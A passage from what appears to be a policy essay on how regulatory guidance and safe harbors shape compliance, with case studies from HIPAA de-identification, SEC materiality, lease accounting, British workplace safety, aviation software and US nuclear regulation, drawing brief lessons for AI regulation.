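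An agency could relieve much of this pressure by readily accepting alternatives to its guidance. Robert Anthony, a legal scholar, argued in an influential 1992 article that agencies often refused because they meant to bind the public while pretending otherwise. Parrillo concluded that the reason is usually not bad faith. Congress creates most of the pressure on firms when it requires approvals and inspections, and officials have other reasons to apply guidance rigidly.

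When an agency excuses one company from following its guidance, competitors complain that they have been following it at their expense. Journalists and members of Congress may suspect favoritism, and other firms will ask for the same exception. The agency could answer these objections by publishing its reasons and treating similar firms alike. But that takes staff time, and exceptions usually need approval from senior officials, who have little time to spare. These officials also tend to support their subordinates. Even a well-run system of exceptions would produce more detailed rules over time, as court precedents do.

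Some officials refuse exceptions simply because they are sure the guidance is right. Parrillo considers this the most troubling reason, because an agency that has made up its mind should go through notice and comment.

His conclusion about motives depends partly on what current and former officials said about their own agencies, and people rarely admit to coercion. But most of the pressures he describes would exist whatever officials intended. A drug company that needs approval will follow the FDA's advice on studies even if the FDA really meant it as advice.

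### Keeping guidance without making it law

Critics of guidance object that it lets officials change what firms must do, or what protection the public gets, without hearing from either. Defenders reply that everyone would be worse off without it. When the Administrative Conference of the United States (2017) adopted Recommendation 2017-5 on the basis of Parrillo's research, it noted that guidance is often quicker and cheaper to produce than a legislative rule, makes decisions more predictable and protects firms from unequal treatment. Guidance can also be easier to understand for firms without a lawyer, and it gives firms early warning. A former FDA official thought drug companies should be grateful to learn that a study design was unacceptable before they had paid for the study.

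The recommendation tries to preserve these advantages while leaving firms a real alternative. It covers policy statements but not interpretive rules, and its main points are these:

- An agency should not treat departure from a policy statement as a violation in itself.
- The document should say prominently that it does not bind the public, and name an official whom people can ask to accept another lawful approach.
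- An agency may order its front-line staff to follow the document, as long as someone more senior can approve a different approach.
- If resources allow, an agency that accepts an alternative should publish its reasons so that others can use it too.

The Conference advised against requiring agencies to invite written comments on all policy statements. An agency short of staff might leave documents in draft indefinitely, which would not help firms that already follow drafts. Officials might also come to see guidance as legitimate enough to replace legislative rules. The recommendation is only advice, and the measures most likely to change officials' behavior, such as training and independent appeals, cost money.

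Presidents and attorneys general have tried to restrict guidance more directly. In November 2017, Attorney General Jeff Sessions told the Justice Department not to use guidance to coerce people outside the federal government. The Biden administration withdrew that policy in 2021, and Attorney General Pam Bondi reinstated it in February 2025. A January 2025 executive order told agencies to identify ten existing regulations for repeal for each new one, and counted guidance documents as regulations. Such measures discourage agencies from issuing guidance, but a company that needs a permit still has good reason to follow the guidance that exists.

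### The 5 percent rule of thumb

Guidance can also keep a legal standard open. Under US securities law, a company's financial statements must not contain material misstatements. A misstatement is material if it would be substantially likely to matter to a reasonable person. Accountants developed a rule of thumb that a misstatement below 5 percent was not material unless something egregious had happened, such as misappropriation by senior managers.

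In *Staff Accounting Bulletin No. 99* (1999), staff of the Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates US securities markets, rejected a 5 percent threshold as the sole test of whether an error is material. They described a company whose errors overstated its net income by 4 percent and its earnings per share by two cents. Its managers and auditor decided the errors were immaterial because no item was wrong by more than 5 percent. The staff wrote that relying exclusively on any percentage "has no basis in the accounting literature or the law".

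The figures imply that the company earned 50 cents a share but reported 52. If analysts had expected 51, the error would have hidden that the company missed their forecast. The staff listed this among the circumstances that can make a small error material, along with errors that turn a loss into a profit, increase managers' pay or conceal an unlawful transaction. They also thought that investors would care about managers who deliberately misstated earnings by just under the threshold, which managers can do when the threshold is a fixed number.

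Accountants could still use a 5 percent threshold as a first step, as long as they then considered everything else. The bulletin therefore resembles the Supreme Court's orders against turning standards into rules, but it is itself guidance, written by agency staff. The SEC stated that staff bulletins are not Commission rules and do not carry the Commission's official approval. This one was still influential. The law firm Akin Gump later warned that relying only on numerical thresholds had become "perilous", since courts were likely to examine all the circumstances.

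Accountants still use numbers, but the 5 percent threshold no longer seems to decide whether an error is material. Acito, Burks and Johnson studied correspondence between the SEC and companies that had found errors in their accounts in *The Materiality of Accounting Errors*. Managers typically compared an error with several benchmarks, most often earnings. In most cases they judged it immaterial even though it exceeded 5 percent of earnings, often by a wide margin and in more than one period. The SEC staff had wanted to catch small errors that mattered, but companies also used the open standard to argue that large errors did not matter. These cases may not be typical, because the SEC has more reason to question a company that dismisses a large error.

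Choudhary, Merkley and Schipper, in *Auditors' Quantitative Materiality Judgements*, used data from the US audit regulator on the thresholds that auditors set. The thresholds were related to companies' income, revenues and assets, and did not seem to come simply from rules of thumb such as 5 percent of pre-tax income. But Congress created that regulator only in 2002, so its data cannot show whether auditors applied 5 percent more mechanically before the bulletin.

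## How do safe harbors narrow what firms do?

The SEC staff refused to let a percentage alone settle whether an accounting error was material, but a safe harbor does let a firm satisfy an open duty by following a short list. A firm that does something else is not automatically in breach, but the open duty still applies, so the firm has to defend its method.

Judges and agencies create many safe harbors. Davies notes in *Ebb and Flow in Safe Harbors* that Congress almost never uses the term "safe harbor" in its statutes, although it is common elsewhere in the law.

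### Safe harbors and sure shipwrecks

When Susan Morse, a law professor at the University of Texas, worked as a tax lawyer, her clients strained to fit inside safe harbors even when the law did not require it. In *Safe Harbors, Sure Shipwrecks*, Morse (2016) compared safe harbors with their opposite, "sure shipwrecks," which define certain conduct as a breach and leave everything else to the open duty. She argued that the two create different incentives.

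*Safe Harbors Aren't Safe For All* (University of Texas School of Law, 2025) gives the example of lobbyists who buy food and drink for public officials. Suppose the law bans "unreasonable" hospitality, but the government promises not to question spending of up to $10. Lobbyists will then tend to spend exactly $10, whether they would otherwise have spent more or less. A lobbyist who would have spent $15 spends $10 to avoid an argument, and one who used to spend $6 out of caution can now spend $10 without any risk.

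Suppose the government instead declares that spending more than $30 is always unreasonable. Lobbyists who spent $50 have to stop, and some may settle at $29. But $29 could still be unreasonable, so a lobbyist who spends $6 has little reason to change, and one who spends $15 is about as uncertain as before. This sure shipwreck rules out the worst conduct and mostly doesn't affect moderate spending, except that some people may wrongly assume that anything up to $30 is allowed.

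If an AI regulator declared that releasing a model that passes test X with no safeguards is always a breach, developers would still have to choose their safeguards and justify the choice. If it instead declared safeguards Y sufficient, most developers would have a good reason to install Y and stop looking for others.

### The firm's choice as a formula

A firm that wants to minimize its expected costs will take the listed route when:

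cost of listed route < cost of own route + (chance of being found in breach × penalty)

Suppose the firm's own method costs $2 million and the listed method costs $5 million. If the firm uses its own method, it has a 10 percent chance of paying a $100 million penalty. That adds an expected $10 million, for a total of $12 million, so the firm uses the listed method and saves an expected $7 million. It would keep its own method only if the chance of a penalty were below 3 percent, so even a firm that was 96 percent sure its method was lawful would give it up.

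Suppose the same firm also has a safer method that costs $7 million, but there is still a 2 percent chance that officials would reject it because it is unfamiliar.

| Route | Cost | Expected penalty | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Own method | $2 million | $10 million | $12 million |
| Listed method | $5 million | None | $5 million |
| Safer method | $7 million | $2 million | $9 million |

Without a safe harbor, the firm would choose the safer method, because $9 million is less than $12 million. The safe harbor leads it to choose the listed method instead. It would do so even if officials were certain to accept the safer method, which would still cost $2 million more than the listed method and bring no extra legal benefit. The safe harbor has made this firm less safe, although the listed method may be a real improvement on the $2 million one.

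The formula leaves out the customers a firm may lose after an accident and the lawsuits it may face that the safe harbor does not block. If the safer method reduced those expected losses by more than $4 million, the firm would keep it. But if a $100 million penalty would bankrupt the firm, it may pay well over the penalty's expected cost to avoid that risk, which makes the list even more attractive.

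Lawmakers could extend the safe harbor to any method at least as safe as the listed one. But someone would then have to measure how safe each method was, and avoiding that measurement is often the reason for having a list.

### When people treat the safe harbor as the limit

The lobbyists in Morse's example decide for themselves how to respond to a safe harbor. In other cases, an employer, school or university decides and someone else bears the consequences. Morse (2025) argues in *The Truth About Safe Harbors* that such intermediaries often treat conduct outside a safe harbor as illegal, even though the law does not address it.

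More than a million US employers use E-Verify, a federal database for checking whether someone may legally work. An employer that checks a new hire with it avoids penalties if the person turns out to be ineligible. An applicant whose name is missing or misspelled can still prove eligibility with other documents, such as a green card. But some employers may refuse to hire anyone the database does not confirm, which saves them from training staff to check documents.

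The effect is clearer in Texas. In 2004 the state's education agency told school districts that it would not flag their special education numbers for audit if no more than 8.5 percent of their students were in such programs. Federal law still required districts to serve every child who qualified. Over the next decade, the statewide share fell from 11.7 percent to 8.6 percent. Other things may have contributed, but the share is unlikely to have stopped so close to 8.5 percent by coincidence. The agency withdrew the policy in 2017 after a federal reprimand.

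Administrators also decide who loses out when an institution changes its practices to fit a safe harbor. In the 1990s the US Department of Education accepted a college's sports program as nondiscriminatory if the proportions of male and female athletes were close to those of the student body. Many colleges could comply by adding women's teams, but some cut men's teams instead. According to Morse, these colleges tended to cut sports such as wrestling and gymnastics, which brought in no revenue and had fewer powerful supporters, and none cut football.

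### Health data: an expert's judgment or 18 deletions

Under the US Privacy Rule, which implements the Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act (HIPAA) of 1996, hospitals and insurers can share health data freely if it no longer identifies anyone. The Department of Health and Human Services' *Guidance on De-identification of Protected Health Information* (2012) explains the two ways to meet this condition, one a duty about probability and the other a checklist.

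The first method is expert determination. Someone with suitable statistical knowledge must conclude that the risk of a recipient identifying a patient is "very small", even if the recipient combines the data with other information it could reasonably obtain. The expert must also document the analysis.

The second is the safe harbor, which requires the organization to remove 18 kinds of identifier. Most are obvious, such as names, telephone numbers, Social Security numbers and full-face photographs. Others could identify someone when combined. The organization must delete every part of a birth or admission date except the year, and it must put everyone aged 90 or over into one group. It can keep the first three digits of a ZIP code only if more than 20,000 people live in the area they cover.

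Besides following the list, the organization must have no actual knowledge that someone could identify a patient from the remaining data. A record that described a patient as the former president of the state university would fail this condition. But HHS interprets the condition narrowly. Reading research on how to re-identify data does not by itself give an organization actual knowledge.

HHS considered setting a maximum risk of re-identification, such as 0.01, but found it "premature to assign mathematical precision" to the "art" of de-identification, according to its explanation quoted in *Twenty Years of the Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act Safe Harbor*. The 2012 guidance still gave no number, as Hunton Privacy Blog's *HHS Publishes Guidance on How to De-Identify Protected Health Information* (2012) noted. An expert may need to reassess the data as technology changes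 and more information becomes available.

No published count appears to exist of how often organizations use each route. *Twenty Years of the Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act Safe Harbor* concludes that, without a threshold for the risk, investigators "fall back on" the list. This is probably because a hospital that takes the other route has to pay an expert, and the regulator may later disagree that the risk was very small. But HIPAA's duty has not hardened completely into a checklist, because the list also removes useful information. A researcher who wants to follow an infection from week to week needs admission dates, so an expert may be worth paying for when the data is valuable.

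### How safe is the list?

The computer scientist Latanya Sweeney estimated in 2000 that a five-digit ZIP code, sex and full date of birth could single out 87 percent of people in the United States. The HIPAA list makes the ZIP code and date of birth less precise. According to *De-identification Methods for Open Health Data*, studies have found that only 4 in 10,000 people remain unique in data that meets the safe harbor. An attacker would still need another source to attach a name to a unique record.

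*A Systematic Review of Re-Identification Attacks on Health Data* examined 14 attacks on health and other data. The attackers identified about 26 percent of records on average, but only two attacks targeted data that met an existing de-identification standard. In the one that used health data, researchers tried to identify about 15,000 patients whose records complied with the HIPAA list and succeeded with two, or 0.013 percent.

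That reassuring result comes from one test with particular outside data. Sweeney and her colleagues later matched hospital records from Maine and Vermont with newspaper stories about people who had gone to the hospital. Even after reducing the records to what the list allows, they could match about 3 percent of the people in the Maine stories and 11 percent of those in the Vermont stories to a single record. These are shares of people in the news, where most patients never appear. Still, the same 18 deletions can leave very different risks depending on what an attacker knows, which an expert has to consider but an organization using the list mostly does not.

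The list has also influenced the other route. Heritage Provider Network, a health care company, wanted to release insurance claims data for a public competition. It aimed to keep the risk no higher than in data that met the safe harbor, and so used the list to set the risk limit that HHS had declined to set. The EU Code uses a similar comparison when it reduces some duties for models that are "similarly safe or safer" than another model. Such comparisons depend on the quality of the reference point. According to *Twenty Years*, HHS derived the HIPAA list somewhat arbitrarily, basing it loosely on Census Bureau rules and a couple of simulation studies.

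Organizations outside the United States have adopted the list too. Canadian health researchers use HIPAA's standards, and Chinese laws and specifications cite the safe harbor. But *Evaluation of Privacy Risks of Patients' Data in China* found little quantitative evidence of how well the list protected patients there. Chinese records often have missing or very general ZIP codes, so the study had to adapt US methods for measuring privacy risk.

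There are better ways to estimate the risk. *A Game Theoretic Framework for Analyzing Re-Identification Risk*, for example, models an attacker who decides whether identifying someone is worth the effort. An organization could use this kind of analysis to support an expert determination, but it has little legal reason to pay for one if the list already meets its needs.

### Lease accounting: a rule that outlived its repeal

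Firms can still favor a listed way to comply even after lawmakers remove it from the main rule. For decades, US companies had to decide whether a lease was enough like a purchase to count as an asset and a debt on the balance sheet. If it was not, they recorded only the rent, which made their debts look smaller.

Two of the old standard's tests were numerical. A lease counted as similar to a purchase if it lasted for at least 75 percent of the asset's useful life, or if the present value of the payments was at least 90 percent of the asset's value. A company could therefore keep the lease of a 20-year machine off its balance sheet by signing for 14 years and 11 months instead of 15 years, as long as the lease met none of the other tests.

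In 2016 the Financial Accounting Standards Board (FASB), which writes US accounting standards, replaced the two figures with principles. Companies now ask whether the lease covers a "major part" of the asset's remaining life, and whether the payments amount to "substantially all" of its value. But in its guidance on applying the new standard, the FASB accepts the old figures of 75 percent and 90 percent as one reasonable approach, which makes them something close to a safe harbor. A company may choose different figures, but it would have to persuade its auditor that they are reasonable.

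Rubli's *ASC 842 Lease Classification*, a vendor's guide to the new standard, calls 75 percent of the asset's life "a widely used starting point". It advises companies to analyze and document their judgment carefully when a lease covers between 65 and 75 percent. Those leases fell below the old test's threshold, so the principle may have made some companies think harder about them. Rubli gives no data on how many companies use the old figures.

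The choice also matters less than it used to, since the new standard puts most leases on the balance sheet either way. Companies have less reason to design a lease around the threshold or spend money developing an alternative to it. The accountants' 5 percent rule of thumb for errors fared differently, probably in part because SEC staff rejected exclusive reliance on it, whereas the FASB endorsed the old lease figures.

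### The case for safe harbors

Small firms often have the most to gain from a safe harbor. During the COVID-19 pandemic, the US government offered loans to businesses that certified in good faith that they needed the money. Many owners were unsure what "need" meant. In May 2020 the Small Business Administration said it would accept the certification of any borrower whose loans, together with those of its affiliates, totaled less than $2 million. The agency reasoned that small borrowers were less likely to have other sources of cash, and it wanted to save its auditors for larger loans. A restaurant owner no longer needed a lawyer's opinion on that question. But the law firm Boies Schiller Flexner doubted how much protection the safe harbor gave, because the agency could still review these loans for compliance with other requirements.

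Economic theory gives some support to making law clear. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Harmful, Harmless, and Beneficial Uncertainty in Law* (2017) describes a model in which firms that care only about expected costs benefit when the law itself becomes more certain, while some kinds of uncertainty about detection and penalties make no difference to them.

Firms also may not use the freedom that removing a list gives them. learninghealthadam's *Risk-based regulation is vague regulation* gives the example of clinical trials, where drug companies checked every piece of data from a trial site against their own electronic records. In 2013 the FDA encouraged them to concentrate on the data that mattered most, but they kept checking everything because they did not want to take a chance. A safe harbor for companies that checked a well-designed sample might have changed their behavior more than general encouragement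 did.

Safe harbors can also spread basic protections. Suppose 90 of 100 firms use a cheap method with a 3 percent yearly chance of an accident, and the other 10 use a careful method with a 0.5 percent chance. Together they can expect 2.75 accidents a year. If a safe harbor moves them all to a listed method with a 1 percent chance, the expected number falls to one, even though the risk at the ten careful firms doubles.

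The result changes if the careful firms can do far more damage. Suppose an accident at one of them is 100 times as harmful as one at any of the others. Expected harm then rises from the equivalent of 7.7 ordinary accidents a year to 10.9. This matters for frontier AI, where a few developers build the most capable models. A safe harbor that improves the average company's precautions could still increase total risk if it gives one of those developers a reason to do less.

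The listed measures also have to work. Requiring a company to write a security policy may lower its chance of paying a penalty without protecting its customers' data in the way that encryption would. The legal scholar Kimberly Krawiec reviewed US laws that reduce a company's liability if it has an "effective" internal compliance program. She found little evidence that such programs reduce misconduct, and growing evidence that they may serve largely as window-dressing. Some US state AI laws also contain safe harbors, and the same objection would apply to any that rewarded paperwork.

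## What happened to probability-based duties in other industries?

HHS declined to put a number on the risk of re-identifying patients, but regulators in four other industries did put numbers on the duties they enforce. British workplace inspectors now mostly compare an employer's precautions with established practice. Aircraft makers still calculate the probability that hardware will fail, but not the probability of a software error. Bank regulators still accept banks' own risk estimates, but only up to a limit. US nuclear regulators moved in the opposite direction, starting with engineering rules and moving toward probabilities.

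### British workplaces: the weighing of risk

Under the Health and Safety at Work etc. Act 1974, British employers must protect their workers "so far as is reasonably practicable". The phrase is older than the Act, and its accepted meaning comes from a court case about a death in a coal mine.

Joseph Edwards, a timberman at Marine Colliery in Wales, was walking along an underground roadway when rock with a hidden defect fell from its side and killed him. The mine's owner, the National Coal Board, was required to make the roof and sides secure unless this was not reasonably practicable. The Board argued that the walls had seemed strong, and that if it had to support this roadway it would have to support every roadway in every mine, which would cost too much. In *Edwards v. National Coal Board* (1949), the Court of Appeal rejected this argument. The Board only had to support the roadways that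 needed it, and it had not worked out which ones those were.

Lord Justice Asquith described the duty as a computation that the owner must make before any accident happens, weighing the risk against the sacrifice, in money, time and trouble, needed to avert it. To escape liability, the owner has to show a "gross disproportion" between the two, with the risk insignificant compared with the sacrifice. SHP's *Legislation and proportionality reckoning with risk* notes that Edwards was a personal-injury claim, not a criminal case, but the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), the national regulator, uses the same test to interpret the criminal duties in the 1974 Act.

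HSE's *ALARP "at a glance"*, an introduction for new staff, illustrates the test with two extreme cases. ALARP stands for "as low as reasonably practicable", which HSE treats as the same duty. Spending £1 million to save five employees from bruised knees would be grossly disproportionate, but spending the same amount to prevent an explosion that could kill 150 people would not.

Most decisions are less obvious. Suppose new equipment would cut the yearly risk of death for each of 50 workers from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 100,000. Over 20 years it would prevent an expected 0.09 deaths. In 2001 HSE's cost-benefit analyses valued preventing one death at about £1 million, so the benefit would be worth about £90,000. An employer would have to buy the equipment at that price, and might have to buy it even at £200,000, because costs can exceed benefits without being grossly disproportionate to them. HSE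 has no formula for how far costs must exceed benefits to be grossly disproportionate, but the gap must be larger when the initial risk is higher.

HSE also published figures for how much risk of death is tolerable. HSE's *Reducing Risks, Protecting People* (2001) gives these yearly limits:

- A risk above 1 in 1,000 for a worker, or 1 in 10,000 for a member of the public, is normally unacceptable whatever the benefits.
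- A risk below 1 in a million is "broadly acceptable".
- Between these levels, a risk is tolerable if the employer has reduced it as far as is reasonably practicable.
- At a major industrial site, an accident that kills 50 or more people should not be more likely than 1 in 5,000.

These numbers decide few cases. HSE called them guidelines and acknowledged that the upper limits "rarely bite". In 1999/2000 the yearly death rate in construction was 1 in 21,438, so a building firm could have had 20 times the average death rate and still stayed within the limit for workers. HSE also acted on risks from gas, which killed about 1 in 1.5 million members of the public each year. That was below the broadly acceptable level, but HSE still took action against landlords who avoided paying for simple safety checks on their tenants' heaters.

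Companies may take the figures more seriously than HSE does. Stanley, Nicholls and colleagues note in *Risk tolerability targets; misconceived, misunderstood and misapplied* that industry widely uses the 2001 document to set its own boundaries for tolerable risk.

### What British inspectors check

HSE inspectors seldom ask for the computation in Edwards and usually check whether the employer has followed "relevant good practice", meaning precautions that HSE has recognized as satisfying the law in the circumstances. These can come from HSE's own publications, technical standards, trade associations or established industry practice. HSE's *Assessing compliance with the law in individual cases* (2003) allows inspectors to accept good practice in place of part or all of the computation. According to HSE's introduction for new staff, inspectors can decide "the great majority of cases" this way.

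An employer may use a different method if it satisfies HSE that the method controls the risk at least as well. Edwards allowed an employer to argue that a precaution cost too much for the small risk it would remove, but HSE's policy normally requires the employer to match the protection that good practice would have provided.

HSE expects employers to take these precautions "irrespective of specific risk estimates". If good practice calls for a guard over a machine's moving parts, the employer must fit one, even though someone who uses the machine for five minutes a year faces much less risk than someone who uses it all day. HSE said a standard of this kind may apply "to the hazard rather than to the risk". The Act still refers to what is reasonably practicable, but in this case moving parts alone trigger the requirement.

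The substitution is well justified, because HSE settles what counts as good practice through discussions with employers, unions and other experts, who have already considered the risks and costs. Thousands of small workshops would gain little from repeating that work, and most could not do it well. HSE's *HID's approach to ALARP decisions*, since-withdrawn guidance for inspectors of hazardous installations, explained that if good practice fully meets the requirement, the company does not in practice have to weigh the risk and the costs itself, although the law still obliges it to.

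Some good practice has extra legal force. Under the 1974 Act, HSE can issue an Approved Code of Practice with the consent of the Secretary of State. The code is a safe harbor because an employer that follows it has done enough to comply with the law on the matters it covers (HSE, 2024). Failing to follow a code is not an offense in itself, but it can shift the burden of proof. If prosecutors prove that an employer did not follow a relevant provision, the court must treat that part of the breach as proved unless the employer shows that it complied with the law in some other way.

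Ordinary HSE guidance does not shift the burden of proof, although following it is normally enough to comply. The Health and Safety Commission, which used to oversee HSE, acknowledged that many businesses wrongly believed guidance imposed obligations on them.

HSE's campaign on engineered stone, a material for kitchen worktops, is a recent example of enforcement based on a short list of precautions. Cutting the stone releases silica dust, which can cause an incurable lung disease. In May, HSE (2026) published guidance telling employers to switch to low-silica stone, use water when cutting it, provide suitable breathing protection and monitor workers' health. It also announced more than 1,000 inspections over the next year. An inspector can see whether a workshop is cutting stone dry without estimating anyone's chance of disease.

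### When good practice is not enough

In *Baker v Quantum Clothing Group Limited* (2011), a divided UK Supreme Court considered how far an employer can rely on an official code. Mrs. Baker had lost some of her hearing in a Nottinghamshire clothing factory, where the noise was between 85 and 90 decibels from 1971 to 1989. A 1972 government code recommended a limit of 90 decibels. The code was not an Approved Code, since it predated the 1974 Act. Her statutory claim came under an older factories law that also used the words "so far as is reasonably practicable".

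The justices held, by three votes to two, that an average employer could rely on the code until the late 1980s, when a proposed European law made a lower limit widely known. They allowed two more years to introduce protection, so Mrs. Baker's employer was not liable. But employers that knew more could not rely on the code for as long. Two others in the litigation had understood by 1983 that noise below 90 decibels could harm some workers, and the court held that they were potentially liable from 1985. The dissenting judges thought that all the employers should have known of the risk by the late 1970s and could have provided ear protection at modest cost.

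HSE also expects more than good practice at sites where one accident could harm many people. Operators of these sites have to work through possible accidents and consider whether any further measure would reduce the risk. HSE gives more weight to sound engineering than to "arguments about the probability of failure" where the potential consequences are severe.

HSE does use probability to advise on new housing near chemical plants. It generally advises against a significant development if a hypothetical resident's yearly risk of death would exceed 10 in a million, does not object on safety grounds below 1 in a million, and looks more closely at cases in between. HSE defines the hypothetical resident, so developers cannot choose assumptions that favor their own projects. Refusing permission for new houses also costs much less than making an existing neighborhood safer.

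The inspectors' guidelines changed little after 2003. In June 2025, HSE was reviewing them and preparing to republish the framework for tolerable risk, but it did not intend to change the framework's principles (HSE, 2025).

### Aviation: one in a billion

US and European aviation rules require only that a catastrophic failure be "extremely improbable". Regulators interpret this open-ended duty in advisory documents as a limit of one in a billion per flight hour.

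The figure came from a rough calculation. Historical records suggested that there was about one serious accident per million flight hours, and that aircraft systems caused about a tenth of these accidents. Regulators wanted new designs to do no worse, which allowed one system-related accident per 10 million hours. They assumed that an airliner had about 100 failure conditions that could be catastrophic. Dividing the allowance equally among these conditions gave each a limit of one in a billion per flight hour.

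Engineers can often show that hardware meets the target by combining the failure rates of its parts. Suppose an aircraft needs at least one of two pumps, and each fails on average once every 100,000 hours. If the failures are independent, the chance that both pumps fail in the same hour is 1 in 10 billion. Engineers don't have to observe a double failure, because they can get the failure rate of a single pump from tests and service records. The weak point is the assumption of independence, since a fire or a maintenance error could disable both pumps.

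Regulators therefore don't rely only on the calculation. The US Federal Aviation Administration's final rule *System Safety Assessments* (2024) also prohibits designs in which a single failure could be catastrophic, even if the manufacturer calculates that the failure is very unlikely.

### Why software has no failure probability

A software error, unlike wear in a pump, is present from the start and causes a failure whenever the right conditions arise. Engineers could in principle describe how often those conditions occur, but they would have to know about the error, and then they would fix it.

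Testing cannot establish such a small probability either. In 1993, NASA researchers Ricky Butler and George Finelli argued that measuring the reliability of life-critical software at these levels was infeasible. To be 95 percent confident that a program fails no more than once in a billion hours, engineers would need about 3 billion hours of realistic testing without a failure. That would take one computer about 340,000 years, or 1,000 computers about 340 years. After any significant change to the program, engineers would have to ask whether the earlier hours still counted.

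Installing a second copy of a program does not protect against an error in it, because both copies contain the same error. Engineers can have different teams write separate versions, but these may still fail together. In a 1986 experiment, John Knight and Nancy Leveson compared 27 programs that students had written independently to the same specification. In a million tests, the programs failed on the same inputs more often than they would have if their failures had been independent. Multiplying the versions' failure rates, as engineers do with pumps, would therefore underestimate how often the versions fail together.

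The industry responded by regulating how developers write and check the software. RTCA, a US standards organization, published the main document, DO-178C, in 2011, and the FAA recognizes it as an acceptable way to comply. The previous version, DO-178B, explained that the available methods for estimating software error rates did not give trustworthy results. DO-178C assigns software a level from A to E based on the worst effect an error could have, and the level determines which objectives apply.

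| Software level | Worst effect of an error | Objectives |
|---|---|---|
| A | Catastrophic | 71 |
| B | Hazardous | 69 |
| C | Major | 62 |
| D | Minor | 26 |
| E | No safety effect | 0 |

Higher levels also require stricter testing and more checks by someone other than the developer. Suppose a program allows reverse thrust only if the aircraft is on the ground and its wheels are turning. At level C, tests have to run every instruction in the program. At level B, they must also cover both outcomes of the decision, allowing reverse thrust and blocking it. At level A, they must also show that each condition can change the outcome by itself. Three tests are enough for this, one with both conditions true and one with each condition false in turn.

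Probability still matters earlier in the process. According to Patmos Engineering's *ARP 4754A Introduction*, a system's assurance level depends on both its architecture and the safety analysis. FAA specialists, or company engineers acting on the FAA's behalf, then check plans, requirements, reviews and test records. They can verify that a developer met all 71 objectives, but nobody has shown that meeting them produces a failure rate of one in a billion.

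The process documents, such as ARP4754A, an industry guideline for developing aircraft systems, are formally optional. *Release of ARP4754B*, by the consultancy DMD Solutions, argues that the FAA made ARP4754A "mandatory" by recognizing it as an acceptable method. This overstates the law, but it makes sense commercially, since an aircraft maker, like a drug company, needs approval before it can sell its product.

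Process objectives offer little protection if engineers misjudge the hazard at the start. Software on Boeing's 737 MAX could push the nose down based on one sensor. Boeing had classified a malfunction as less than catastrophic, partly because it expected pilots to react quickly. Faulty sensor readings activated the software before crashes in 2018 and 2019 that killed 346 people. The software had followed its specification, so better testing against that specification would not have corrected the mistakes, which were in the design and the safety assessment.

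### Nuclear power: from engineering rules to probabilities

The US Atomic Energy Act requires "adequate protection" of public health and safety but does not define it. Regulators at first applied this duty through engineering rules. Designers had to show that a reactor could survive certain accidents, such as a break in its largest cooling pipe, even if a safety component failed at the same time. A 1974 rule limited the temperature of the metal around the fuel to 2,200°F in such an accident. Regulators could check compliance without knowing how often large pipes break.

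In 1975 a government study led by Norman Rasmussen, an engineer at MIT, tried to calculate the risk of a nuclear meltdown. His team worked through chains of events that could cause one. For example, if a particular leak happens once in 1,000 years and emergency cooling then fails one time in 100, that chain would cause a meltdown once in 100,000 years. By adding up the chains, the team estimated that a reactor had about a 1 in 20,000 chance of melting its core each year.

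Independent reviewers concluded in 1978 that Rasmussen's study had greatly understated its uncertainty, and in January 1979 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) withdrew its endorsement of the study's executive summary. Two months later, a reactor core partially melted at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. The accident began with minor equipment faults. Coolant escaped through a stuck valve, and operators misread the situation and reduced the emergency cooling. Although its total risk estimate may have been unreliable, the study had found that small leaks and human errors contributed much of the risk. The engineering rules had concentrated on large pipe breaks and largely missed this weakness.

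In 1986 the NRC adopted two safety goals for nuclear plants. A plant should add no more than 0.1 percent to the risk of accidental death for an average person living within a mile, and no more than 0.1 percent to the risk of fatal cancer for people within 10 miles. Americans' yearly risk of accidental death was about 5 in 10,000, so the first goal allowed a plant to add about 5 in 10 million. The second allowed it to add about 2 in a million.

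These figures are hard to apply to a particular plant, because the effect on its neighbors depends on the weather, evacuation and how radiation affects health. The NRC therefore came to use two stand-ins:

- Core damage frequency is the yearly chance that the reactor's fuel is badly damaged. The usual goal is no more than 1 in 10,000.
- Large early release frequency is the yearly chance of a major escape of radioactive material before neighbors can evacuate. The usual goal is no more than 1 in 100,000.

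The stand-ins let analysts stop before the most speculative part of the calculation. If an early release would kill 3 percent of the people living nearby, and 1 release occurred every 100,000 years, each person's yearly risk would be 3 in 10 million, within the goal of 5 in 10 million. A plant that met the stand-in would then also meet the health goal, as long as the 3 percent estimate is not too low.

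### How the NRC uses the numbers

Probability began to affect everyday decisions in the 1990s. In 1995 the NRC decided to use risk analysis more widely, and in 1998 it published guidance for plant owners who wanted to change their licenses. It normally considers changes that raise core damage frequency by less than 1 in a million per year. It may consider increases of up to 1 in 100,000 per year if the plant's total stays below about 1 in 10,000, but it does not normally consider larger ones. The owner must also preserve safety margins and several independent layers of protection.

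Since 2000 the NRC has also used probability to grade many of the problems its inspectors find. Suppose a broken pump raises a plant's core damage frequency from 2 in 100,000 to 10 in 100,000 per year, and the owner leaves it broken for three months. The added risk is a quarter of 8 in 100,000, or 2 in 100,000. The NRC would grade this "yellow", the second most serious of four colors, and inspect the plant more closely. The same fault lasting one day would add about 2 in 10 million and be graded "green", the least serious.

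Several things make these calculations usable. Plants regularly test their pumps, valves and generators, so analysts have a lot of data on how often this equipment fails. Engineering societies have written standards for the models, and outside experts review them. The NRC also has its own risk model of each operating plant, which it can use to check the owner's results.

The numbers are much less certain for events outside this experience. Before the 2011 Fukushima disaster, the world's power reactors had run for about 14,500 reactor-years. Counting Three Mile Island, Chernobyl and the three reactors at Fukushima, that is one severe core accident per 2,900 reactor-years, a rate more than three times the US goal. The comparison is crude because it combines different designs, countries and decades. But Fukushima showed how one cause, a tsunami, can disable equipment whose failures analysts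 might model as independent. The NRC's figures are therefore better for comparing a plant's risk with a working pump and with a broken one than for establishing how safe the plant is overall.

Probability supplemented the engineering rules but did not replace most of them. The NRC's safety goals are not legal limits, and the agency has been reluctant to make them so. In March 2024 the commissioners told their staff to remove the numerical health goals from Part 53, a draft licensing rule for advanced reactors. That October the NRC proposed a version that would instead have applicants choose suitable measures of overall risk and justify their targets.

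In May 2025 President Trump ordered the NRC to revise its regulations wholesale and issue final rules by November 2026. He also told the agency to reconsider the principle that radiation exposure should be "as low as reasonably achievable", which resembles the British duty, and to consider adopting fixed limits. US nuclear regulation can therefore become more probabilistic in reactor licensing while moving toward fixed limits on radiation.

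### Banking: letting firms calculate their own risk

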